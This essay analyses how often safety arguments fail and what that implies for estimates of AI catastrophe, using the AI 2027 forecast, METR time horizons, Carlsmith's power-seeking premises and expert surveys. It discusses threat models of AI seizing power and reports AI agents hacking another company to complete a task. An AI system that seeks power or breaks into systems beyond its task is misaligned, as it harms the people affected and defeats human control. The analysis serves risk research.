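*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) presents a mathematical model of a safety case that combines tests with a proof. The claim is that a program fails less than once in 1,000 demands. In the first argument, the program passes thousands of tests, but the standard for judging the results may be wrong. In the second, a proof shows that the program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. The two arguments are linked because people who misunderstand what the program should do may get both the standard and the specification wrong.

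In one example, either argument alone leaves 12% doubt, and both together leave 4.5%. This is a large improvement, although the doubt would fall to 1.4% if the arguments were independent. In another example, the standard and the specification each have a 20% chance of being wrong, with a 10% chance that both are. The tests alone leave 7.4% doubt, and adding the proof reduces it only to 6.2%.

Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which a successful proof lowered confidence in a program. In one, 10,006 successful tests had raised confidence to 99.96%, and adding the proof lowered it to 96.7%. The expert in this example thought the program had only about a 1% chance of being free of faults. If the specification was correct, the proof attempt would almost certainly have exposed any fault, but Littlewood and Wright assumed that any program would pass if the specification was wrong. The successful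 proof therefore raised the probability that the specification was wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. This lowered confidence because the expert also believed that a program with a wrong specification would probably be unreliable.

Some beliefs in this example look unrealistic, such as the expert's initial near certainty that the specification was correct. Littlewood and Wright do not claim that real experts would face the same problem. But a safety review can be uninformative for a similar reason. If reviewers would approve 95% of harmless experiments and 90% of dangerous ones, their approval lowers the odds of danger by only about 5%. If they would instead approve only 10% of dangerous ones, their approval lowers the odds by almost 90%.

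## Whether these error rates apply to arguments about advanced AI

None of the error records described so far comes from arguments about how dangerous advanced AI would be. Engineers can test a reactor's pumps before relying on them, but nobody can test an AI system that doesn't exist yet, so judgements about its dangers depend heavily on argument. Anyone estimating how often such arguments fail has to decide whether error rates from mathematics, physics or engineering apply to them.

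A typical argument that advanced AI is dangerous depends on four claims: companies will build AI systems that outperform people at most tasks, some of these systems will pursue goals that their developers did not intend, the developers will not correct this in time, and the systems will then be able to take control or kill people. People who argue that advanced AI will be safe typically reject at least one of these claims. For example, progress may stall, or developers may solve the problem because customers want products that follow instructions. Both arguments depend on predictions about technology that nobody has built, so they are open to many of the same mistakes.

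### How AI arguments compare with vetted science

The table compares AI arguments, for danger or for safety, with three kinds of work whose errors people have studied.

| | Mathematical proof | Collider safety report | Reactor risk assessment | Argument about advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | Exact | Mostly measurable | Mostly measurable | Often loose |
| Steps | Many, mostly written down | About 30 in one case | Very many, mostly written down | Few written down, many implied |
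| Outside checks | Referees and later users | A few critics | Regulators and later studies | Uneven, often online |
| Feedback | Counterexamples | Observations of stars | Component failures, rare meltdowns | Early milestones, but not the catastrophe |
| Novelty | Varies | New machines, mostly old theory | Mostly familiar machines | Systems that do not exist yet |
| Authors' motives | Want the theorem to be true | Want to run the experiment | Want a licence | Money, careers or beliefs on both sides |

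When a term is loosely defined, the choice of definition can change a conclusion by decades. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics. Their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published in AI as Normal Technology, gives another example. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%, but the question defined parity as performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the forecast but think it has little bearing on policy. An argument fails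 if its only evidence that AI will be able to replace workers or seize power is exam results.

AI arguments usually have few explicit steps, which leaves less room for slips in arithmetic. But a claim such as "developers will not correct this in time" contains many unstated assumptions about companies, governments and the technology. Some authors make the steps explicit. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, calculates the risk from conditional probabilities and stresses that their uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Such a calculation covers only the paths to catastrophe that its author has thought of, so an overlooked path makes the total too low, as in a reactor assessment.

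Arguments about advanced AI differ most from other scientific arguments in the feedback they get. Weather forecasters soon learn whether it rained, but nobody can learn from a series of AI catastrophes. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting deaths caused by AI so far would not help, because there are too few to establish a trend and they would reflect today's systems rather than the future ones people worry about.

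A good record on other forecasts is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet it would take about 100 million forecasts for the more accurate forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. The same rules can give a forecaster a very bad score for calling an event impossible if it then happens, but nobody would be alive to score a forecast after human extinction. Track records therefore cannot correct extreme estimates, whether high or low.

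Motives can distort both kinds of argument too. Ord and colleagues warn of expectation bias, the tendency to reach the answer one wants, which they expect to affect both advocates who hope to show safety and protesters who hope to show danger. Narayanan and Kapoor describe only reasons for overestimating AI risk. For example, people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They leave out reasons for underestimating it, such as the financial reason that companies selling AI have to believe it is safe. They do so because they think the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom. That may be a sound rule for policy, but it doesn't show which arguments are more often wrong.

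### A bug in the AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. An accompanying model estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One version extended a trend in time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a person.

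The AI 2027 project reported that hundreds of people had reviewed the text, although some had seen only parts of it. About two months later, titotal, a computational physicist, published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), which examined the code as well as the text.

Much of the critique concerns a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The time for infinitely many doublings is then:

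4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches infinity in less than four years, whatever the starting point. Under this model, even an AI system that could only do tasks lasting a nanosecond would become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. The forecasters also allowed for no uncertainty in the 10% figure, although it is one of the most influential numbers in the model.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends the idea of an infinite time horizon. An AI system that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. This is a reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth eventually, but not to choose 10% over 5%. Using 5% would double the 45 months to 90.

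The group rejected most of titotal's criticisms, but it confirmed a bug in the code that estimated how much AI speeds up AI research. Fixing the bug delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. This fix and other corrections and improvements, some from a second critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

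The forecast no longer supported the conclusion that a superhuman coder would probably arrive by the end of 2027, because the probability fell below half, but it still supported the weaker conclusion that this was a serious possibility. The AI Futures Project says the weaker conclusion is the one it wanted to support. A new model in December 2025 put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original April model had, and the group attributes more of this change to better modelling than to new evidence. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), later work has moved the dates slightly earlier.

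Errors in such models can also make transformative AI seem further away than it is. According to the AI Futures Project, an earlier model by Tom Davidson contained large errors in some key estimates, and correcting them moved its median date for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

The case also suggests that a quick independent check may find little. *The practical value of flawed models* describes how its author had already explored the forecast's code and distrusted the accelerating curve enough to give it almost no weight, but still missed how strange the curve was and several other problems that titotal found.

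### Corrections to AI measurements

Forecasts of this kind rely on data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR tests each system on about 230 tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate against task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

In March 2026 METR corrected its curve-fitting program, which had mistakenly included a penalty that made every curve too shallow (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). For the strongest systems, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty had exaggerated their abilities. Removing it reduced the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

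This correction hardly affects the broader conclusion that time horizons are growing fast. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. At that rate, a system with a 20% shorter horizon is only about two months behind. The correction also makes the trend slightly less steep, because it lowers recent values more than older ones.

Other choices in the analysis affect the estimates more than the mistake did. Claude Opus 4.6, the best-performing system at the time, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes on all the tasks, but 7 hours and 11 minutes when METR left out the publicly available ones. In another test, METR replaced the system's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. This improved the system's record but lowered its horizon from 12 hours to nine, because the fitted curve no longer had to be flatter to account for a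 few failures on easy tasks.

METR finds that reasonable alternatives generally stay within its published margins of error, which are often a factor of two in either direction. The lengths of the longest tasks are the least certain, because METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In a reply to the LessWrong post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, someone who appears to be on METR's team accepts that the horizon of Opus 4.6 is too long for METR to measure accurately.

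Correcting errors in another test, FrontierMath, raised the scores of AI systems. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives a final figure of 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, so the original set must have had about 350.

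If each of these errors had made the official answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58%. Scores rose after the corrections, but the ranking of AI systems stayed broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The original test was therefore a fair guide to which system was best, but it understated every system's mathematical ability.

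None of these cases gives a failure rate for arguments about AI risk. People know about the *AI 2027* bug and METR's mistake because somebody found them, and there is no list of comparable forecasts and measurements that needed no correction. FrontierMath has a complete denominator, but it consists of exam questions. The rate from Bianchi and colleagues also has a complete denominator. Their program flagged a potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36% of machine-learning papers, but few of those papers are about catastrophe. A wrong date or test score also doesn't necessarily undermine an argument that advanced AI would be dangerous whenever it arrives.

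### Whether rates from vetted science are a minimum

One view is that arguments about AI must fail at least as often as published science, because they are more speculative and fewer people check them before publication. titotal comes close to this view in a critique of *AI 2027*, warning that blog posts, including the critique itself, are "error-ridden by default". titotal also objects that the forecast lacks the strong theory or testing against data that a physicist would expect before acting on a model.

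The table supports this view on most points, but an argument that is checked less before publication is not always checked less overall. *AI 2027* received a line-by-line critique within about two months, whereas Roos's false theorem remained in use for 41 years. Most AI arguments attract far less attention than *AI 2027* did, so it makes sense to judge each one by the scrutiny it has received.

The failure rate also depends on how strong an argument's conclusion is. A single counterexample refutes a theorem, and a small mistake can invalidate a forecast of the month an event will happen. The conclusion that advanced AI might plausibly cause a catastrophe can hold despite many mistakes of that size.

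Defenders of such broad claims can add that several routes lead to the same conclusion. An AI system might cause a catastrophe because it pursues the wrong goal, because a criminal misuses it, or because competing companies deploy it too early. If each route has a 60% chance of containing a fatal flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three routes fail is 0.6³, or about 22%. The combined argument would then be more reliable than one with a failure rate of one in three, the share of papers in which Bergman found an error.

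However, these routes share a premise, that companies will build AI systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. If that premise has a 40% chance of being false, and each route still has a 60% chance of failing overall, the chance that all three fail rises to about 42%. Someone arguing for safety can therefore rule out every route at once with a sound argument that progress will stall. Without one, they have to rule out each route separately, including any that nobody has thought of.

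The defence also works only if the routes are known in advance. If a person invents a new route whenever a critic blocks the old one, the argument can never fail, so its survival is little evidence that it is right. The CERN physicists faced a similar suspicion when they replaced one argument about black holes with another. Having several routes also does not make a precise estimate reliable. If an estimate of 10% adds up the risk from three routes and one of them contributes nothing, the estimate is wrong, even though some risk remains.

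Error rates from vetted science are therefore a reasonable minimum for arguments that give exact dates or probabilities of AI catastrophe, but not for a broad claim with several well-defined and largely independent routes.

### Whether any reference class fits

Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead that no suitable reference class exists. They consider past experience a very good guide to coin tosses and a fairly good one to car accidents, for which the choice of data might change an insurer's estimate by 20%. They think it is less reliable for political events and useless for estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Forecasters have compared this event to animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI system or lose control of it.

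They argue that theory cannot replace the missing data. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates size to frequency, but no comparable theory exists for technological progress and government. They add that a model cannot be used to estimate the probability that it is wrong, or the risk if it is. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that estimates of AI catastrophe have little empirical support. He accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but recommends that policymakers also use methods for handling uncertainty that do not require probabilities.

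In Ord and colleagues' correction, this objection is much stronger against P(X|¬A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, than against P(¬A), the chance that the argument fails. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts apply in full to P(X|¬A) because the catastrophe would be unprecedented. There is more evidence about P(¬A), because people have made many arguments that extend a trend, multiply guesses or apply a theory to new conditions. The chance that a model of AI is wrong can't be calculated from the model itself, but the record of similar models can provide some evidence about it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe the lack of a reference class for AI risk as "a matter of degree, not kind".

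People who refuse to use a number still have to make a judgement. The AI Futures Project gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over a career. A person who ignores AI because forecasts of it are speculative is in effect assuming that it will not disrupt legal careers soon. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly asked how they could be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if estimates of that risk are so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a good reason to reject precise probabilities of AI catastrophe, but it applies equally to confident claims that the risk is negligible.

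### An explicit adjustment

A third approach is to start from a known error rate and explicitly adjust it for the differences. Ord and colleagues, for example, took the error rate for hospital drug doses and assumed risk analysts would do 10 to 20 times better.

Eli Lifland, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, makes a similar allowance for mistakes he has not found. An earlier model gave December 2028 as the median date for a superhuman coder, but he chose 2030, partly because the model might be wrong. The AI Futures Project's later model gave late 2030 for full automation of coding. He moved this to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors and a possible shortage of data, and moved the 90th-percentile date from 2062 to 2085. Lifland now thinks his first adjustment was in the right direction, but he bases this on a newer model from the same team, since the technology has not yet arrived.

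The calculation below applies this approach to P(¬A) for a novel argument about AI. It starts from the 13% to 33% failure rate suggested by Bergman's reviews of mathematics papers, then adjusts it using multipliers that are all judgements rather than measurements. Multiplying the percentages directly could give a result above 100%, so the calculation uses odds, the chance of failure divided by the chance of success. The odds are about 0.15 for a 13% failure rate and 0.5 for 33%.

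| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds of failure | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Looser terms | × 1 | × 2 |
| Less checking before publication | × 1 | × 2 |
| Conditions that nobody has observed | × 2 | × 5 |
| Several routes to the conclusion | × 0.3 | × 1 |
| **Final odds of failure** | **0.09** | **10** |
| **Chance of failure** | **8%** | **91%** |

The low value for terms and checking is 1 because some authors define their terms carefully and publish work that critics have already examined. Novelty has the largest multiplier because theories often fail when people apply them to new conditions, as Kelvin did. The multiplier for several routes can be as low as 0.3 when the routes are largely independent, and is 1 when the argument has only one route or every route depends on the same doubtful premise.

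The range of 8% to 91% is very wide partly because each end assumes that every judgement errs in the same direction. Using the geometric mean of each range's endpoints gives a chance of failure of about 49%. Without the multiplier for novelty, it would be about 23%, so it makes sense for people who disagree about the result to look at novelty first. The 49% figure may be too high if the multipliers overlap. For example, authors may use loose terms because nobody has observed the thing they are describing, in which case the calculation counts one problem twice.

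As a rough check, the record of scientific theories suggests that an accepted theory in a young field has a 15% to 70% chance of lasting. An argument that needs one such theory to be right therefore has at least a 30% chance of failing. The 8% figure is realistic only for an argument that does not depend on any single untested theory.

The range applies equally to arguments that advanced AI will be dangerous and arguments that it will be safe, provided they have the same weaknesses. Someone who gives a new argument about AI only a one in 1,000 chance of failing is claiming that it is far more reliable than the average mathematics paper, and needs specific evidence for this. Someone who dismisses every such argument as worthless would also need evidence for that view.

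### Data that could replace the judgements

The random-sample study of risk calculations proposed earlier could be adapted to arguments about AI. Researchers could sample from all reports published in a given period that give a probability of catastrophe or claim that the risk is negligible. Ord and colleagues recommend dividing reviewers into a "blue" team that tries to assess the risk objectively and a "red" team that tries to demonstrate a danger, with several rounds of mutual criticism. For arguments that AI is dangerous, a fair study would also need a team that tries to demonstrate safety.

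Planted errors, such as a missing assumption or a term that changes its meaning halfway through, would show how many flaws the teams overlook.

Measuring the effect of novelty requires arguments with known outcomes. Historians could collect predictions about earlier technologies from before anyone had built them, including forgotten and successful predictions as well as famous mistakes. If these predictions failed three times as often as predictions about familiar technologies, that ratio could replace the guess of two to five.

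Forecasts of AI milestones would provide faster feedback. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting clearly defined test results and economic effects because forecasters can build a track record on them. The AI Futures Project also wants its models to make predictions that people can check before AGI arrives, such as time horizons and how much AI speeds up coding. Such records would test the parts of an argument that concern progress, but not the claim that people would lose control of a more powerful system.

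Even a modest study would be more informative than the multipliers. If careful reviewers found that half of a random sample of 100 arguments had failed, the 95% confidence interval would be about 40% to 60%, before allowing for flaws the reviewers missed.

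## What the error rates imply for estimates of AI catastrophe

Ord and colleagues expected their correction to make almost no difference to moderate risks, perhaps turning 10% into 10.001%, because they had in mind arguments that rarely fail. Novel arguments about advanced AI probably fail much more often, so the correction can change moderate estimates too. If an argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% but has a 30% chance of failing, and the chance of catastrophe is 1% if the argument fails, the corrected estimate is 7.3%.

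A shorter notation makes the formula easier to use here. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, ε the chance that the argument fails, and q the probability of catastrophe if it does. The corrected probability is:

P = (1 − ε)p + εq

As before, the correction moves the estimate towards q. The change is ε(q − p).

### The floor and the ceiling

Suppose a report argues that developers will keep AI systems under control, and puts the risk of catastrophe at one in 10,000. A reader gives the argument a 30% chance of failing, which is well inside the range of 8% to 91% estimated earlier, and thinks the risk is 5% if it does fail. The corrected risk is:

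0.7 × 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.05 ≈ 1.5%

This is 150 times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. If the report had put the risk at 5%, the correction would have changed nothing, because the reader would expect the same risk whether or not the argument was sound.

Now suppose another report argues that catastrophe is 95% likely. A different reader also gives the argument a 30% chance of failing, but thinks the risk is 10% if it does. The corrected risk is:

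0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 69.5%

The chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 5% to 30.5%, about six times the report's figure.

The extreme values of p give the limits of what an argument can establish. If a report calls catastrophe impossible, p is 0 and the corrected risk is εq, the lowest probability that stays reasonable once the reader allows for argument failure. If a report calls catastrophe certain, p is 1 and the corrected risk is 1 − ε(1 − q), the highest reasonable probability. The floor is 1.5% for the first reader, and the ceiling is 73% for the second.

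The table gives the floor for a range of inputs. The last column gives the ceiling for the same values of q.

| Chance that the argument fails (ε) | Floor if q = 0.1% | Floor if q = 1% | Floor if q = 10% | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 90–91% |
| 33% | 0.033% | 0.33% | 3.3% | 67–70% |

The floor ranges from one in a million to 3.3%, a 33,000-fold difference, depending on the inputs. Only the last two rows are realistic for most new arguments about AI, and even in those rows the highest floor is 330 times the lowest.

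The ceiling is much less sensitive to q. When q is small, the ceiling is close to 1 − ε, so two people who agree on the failure rate will nearly agree on the ceiling, even if one puts q at 0.1% and the other at 10%. So it is easier to show that a 95% estimate is too high than that a 0.01% estimate is too low. The exception is when other arguments make catastrophe likely even if this one fails, because q is then large and the ceiling is close to 100%.

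### Carlsmith's six premises

Some published estimates come from an explicit calculation. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The argument has six premises, and Carlsmith gave each a probability on the condition that the earlier ones are true:

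1. People will be able to build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Building systems that do not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
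5. This will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. The loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential (95%).

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to over 10%.

The chance of argument failure, ε, is the chance that the calculation itself is misleading, for instance because the probabilities are biased or because catastrophe could happen in a way that the premises do not cover. On these figures there is a 95% chance that at least one premise is false, but ε does not include this because the product already allows for false premises.

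Carlsmith discusses several such errors. People may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the result. They may also underestimate how much the truth of one premise should raise their confidence in the next. Both errors would make the 5% estimate too low. He also gives reasons it could be too high. He suspects that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, and notes that most people he talks to about AI are unusually worried about it.

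He tried to "hazily incorporate" these last two doubts into his probabilities, and said he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios outside the premises. A reader who applied the full correction to his estimate would therefore count some of the same doubts twice.

In this case the mistake would be small. With ε at 30% and q anywhere from 1% to 10%, the correction moves 5% to between 3.8% and 6.5%. Disagreements about the premises matter more. Carlsmith's result ranged from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises, and his 2022 revision was also larger than the correction. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, considers 5% "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

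Criticism can also lower the estimate. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to recent theorems about whether AI systems with many different goals would seek power. If a reader found these challenges persuasive enough to lower the probability of the fourth premise from 65% to 10%, the product would fall to 0.8%. The reader could instead leave that probability unchanged and raise ε, but doing both would count the same objection twice.

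### Correcting twice

Correcting twice changes extreme estimates more. If a forecaster has already allowed for a 30% chance of failure and a reader does so again, the argument keeps 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of its weight, as if it had a 51% chance of failing. The corrected risk of 1.5% in the earlier example would rise to 2.6%, and the 69.5% would fall to 51.7%. Further corrections would bring every estimate closer to q.

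A reader who thinks a forecaster allowed too little for error should correct only for the error the forecaster left out. If the reader thinks the argument has a 30% chance of failing and the forecaster allowed for 20%, the argument should get 70% of the weight, but the forecaster gave it 80%. Since 0.7/0.8 is 0.875, the further correction should use an error probability ε of 12.5%. This works only if the reader and the forecaster agree on q, the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails.

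Whether a reader should correct a published figure depends on what kind of figure it is. The output of a calculation usually holds only if the calculation is sound, whereas a person's overall belief should already include their doubts about their own reasons. AI as Normal Technology quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks risk assessors to include their own proneness to error in their "all-things-considered" probabilities. The paper adds that people who forecast AI risk worry about this a lot.

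The best-known forecasts of AI catastrophe come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022. AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, spent months trying to persuade one another. *AI as Normal Technology* reports that the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The middle half of the experts gave answers from 0.25% to 12%.

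Applying the correction to the superforecasters' median, with ε at 30% and q at 5%, would raise it to about 1.8%. But the superforecasters' written explanations did not rely on quantitative models, so there is no calculation to correct. The 1.8% figure would be right only if they had not allowed for the chance that they were wrong, despite spending months hearing opposing arguments. About 85% of that figure would come from q, the reader's own guess, which at 5% is higher than even the experts' median.

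### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a newer set of forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, deliberately leaves out uncertainty about how fast AI will progress. In May and June 2026, a panel estimated the chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

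Here the correction is appropriate, because the experts had to assume a speed of progress. Someone who expects slow progress but sees a 30% chance that it will be rapid should combine the two figures:

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%

This is only approximate, since it ignores speeds in between and treats a panel's medians as one person's beliefs. It also corrects only for a mistake about speed. The 2% and the 10% should already include any doubts the experts had about their other reasons.

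Surveys are harder to interpret. The research group AI Impacts regularly asks AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In its latest survey, conducted in December 2024 but published in September 2026, the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The median had been 5% in 2023. However, AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that one of four wordings had already produced a median of 10% in 2023, so rewording the question can shift the median as much as it shifted between the surveys.

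As in 2023, the wording of another question mattered even more. The median date was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. Answers that depend so much on wording probably don't come from a worked-out argument, and no value of ε would correct for that. Portfolio adds the survey's own caution that even experts may judge an unprecedented risk poorly.

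Public statements by individuals are usually too vague for the correction to be useful. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain*. With ε at 30% and q at 5%, the correction would lower 10% to 8.5%. That difference means little because Hubinger gave only a lower bound and Hinton was guessing.

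### What extreme estimates require

The floor and the ceiling are more useful for testing extreme beliefs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's estimates of existential risk from AI, including less than 0.01% from the AI scientist Yann LeCun, more than 95% from Yudkowsky and 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The list comes from secondary sources, and the people on it may have different catastrophes in mind. If the figures are overall beliefs, they don't need correcting, but a reader can still work out what else each person would have to believe.

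The risk of catastrophe can be below 0.01% only if the chance that the argument for safety fails, multiplied by the risk if it does fail, is also below 0.01%. If LeCun's reasons for expecting safety have a 30% chance of failing, the risk in that case must be below about one in 3,000.

For the risk to exceed 95%, the chance that Yudkowsky's argument fails, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe if it does, must be below 5%. If the risk would be only 10% without the argument, the argument must have less than a 5.6% chance of failing. Bergman found wrong results in 13% of the mathematics papers he reviewed, more than twice that rate. If the argument had a 30% chance of failing, the risk without it would have to be above 83%, which would take other strong reasons to expect catastrophe. Yampolskiy's figure requires an argument with less than a 1 in 900 chance of failing, again assuming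 a 10% risk without it.

Less extreme claims are easier to defend. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Soares said he considers human extinction the most likely outcome. If that means a probability above 50%, it is compatible with the 73% ceiling from the earlier example, but his argument, if sound, would have to make extinction at least 67% likely.

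### Whether every alarming claim gets a floor

Because no rebuttal is certain, it may seem that anyone can invent a catastrophe and demand that others take it seriously. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable so that they do not resemble religious arguments. A minimum probability of catastrophe that no argument can reduce to zero seems to fail this test.

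Every claim gets a floor above zero, but the floor is negligible when q is, as in the pink unicorn example. AI deserves a higher floor only if there is evidence for a higher q. The Los Angeles Times reports that 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company in the summer of 2026 to solve a problem. This shows that AI systems can cause harm while pursuing a task, but hacking a company is very different from killing hundreds of millions of people. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that attempts to build a deadly virus would more likely fail, because one misplaced piece ruins the whole. Evidence of this kind can raise or lower the floor, though never to zero.

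The minimum probabilities assigned to different dangers must also add up to a believable total. If 100 unrelated claims each had a 1% chance of coming true, the chance of at least one coming true would be 63%. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, assuming rapid AI progress, put the chance of a catastrophe of any kind by 2100 at 15%, compared with 10% for an AI catastrophe. That leaves roughly five percentage points for everything else, enough for about five separate claims with a minimum of 1% each. Anyone who gives more claims that minimum has to defend a higher total.

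### Whether q is invented

A second objection is that the floor depends on q, a subjective probability that nobody can measure. AI as Normal Technology describes subjective probabilities as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Anyone who acts on an unadjusted estimate of one in 10,000 without choosing q is still assuming either that the argument cannot fail or that the risk is also one in 10,000 if it does.

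The floor can instead be used to set a condition on q, as Ord and colleagues did for the LHC. If an argument for safety has a 30% chance of failing, the total risk can be below one in 1,000 only if q is below about one in 300. Forecasts such as the panel's 10% for rapid progress can help people judge whether q is that low, with the advantage that the person using them did not choose the number. But they are still judgements, and a probability for the deaths of 10% of humanity is too high to use as the probability of extinction.

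### When a floor changes a decision

AI as Normal Technology also objects to basing policy on these estimates, arguing that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Even a 1% chance of billions of deaths would seem to justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development, so a guess about whether the risk is 0.01% or 1% could decide how a government acts. The essay recommends policies that suit a wide range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

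This is a good reason not to base a ban on a floor alone, but it doesn't justify treating the floor as zero. Some decisions are the same whichever inputs a person chooses. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, about 10% of the world's population, and a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk. The measure would save 80 lives on average at the lowest floor in the table, one in a million, and about 2.6 million at the highest, 3.3%.

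At every floor in the table, therefore, a measure that costs the equivalent of ten lives is worthwhile and one that costs the equivalent of ten million is not. Supporters of the more costly measure need evidence that the risk is well above the floor. For measures in between, the decision depends on ε and q, and better estimates of them could change it.

Some rules set a fixed threshold instead of comparing costs and benefits. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many risk frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, which would normally make protective measures mandatory. A floor is never higher than q, so doubt about safety arguments cannot bring the risk above 10% unless q is above 10%. Applying such a rule therefore requires direct evidence that catastrophe is likely.

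Whether the risk crosses a threshold can also depend on how catastrophe is defined. IDM reports that a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Their definition included financial losses above $100 billion. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert estimated a probability of 1% by 2030 with rapid progress and 0.08% with slow progress, both far below 10%.

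The floor of 1.5% makes no difference to people who already put the risk higher, at 10% for example. The ceiling matters more to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. Suppose a desperate measure would prevent an AI catastrophe but had an 80% chance of causing an equally bad disaster. The measure would look worthwhile to someone who put the risk from AI at 95%, but at the corrected figure of 69.5% it would make disaster more likely.
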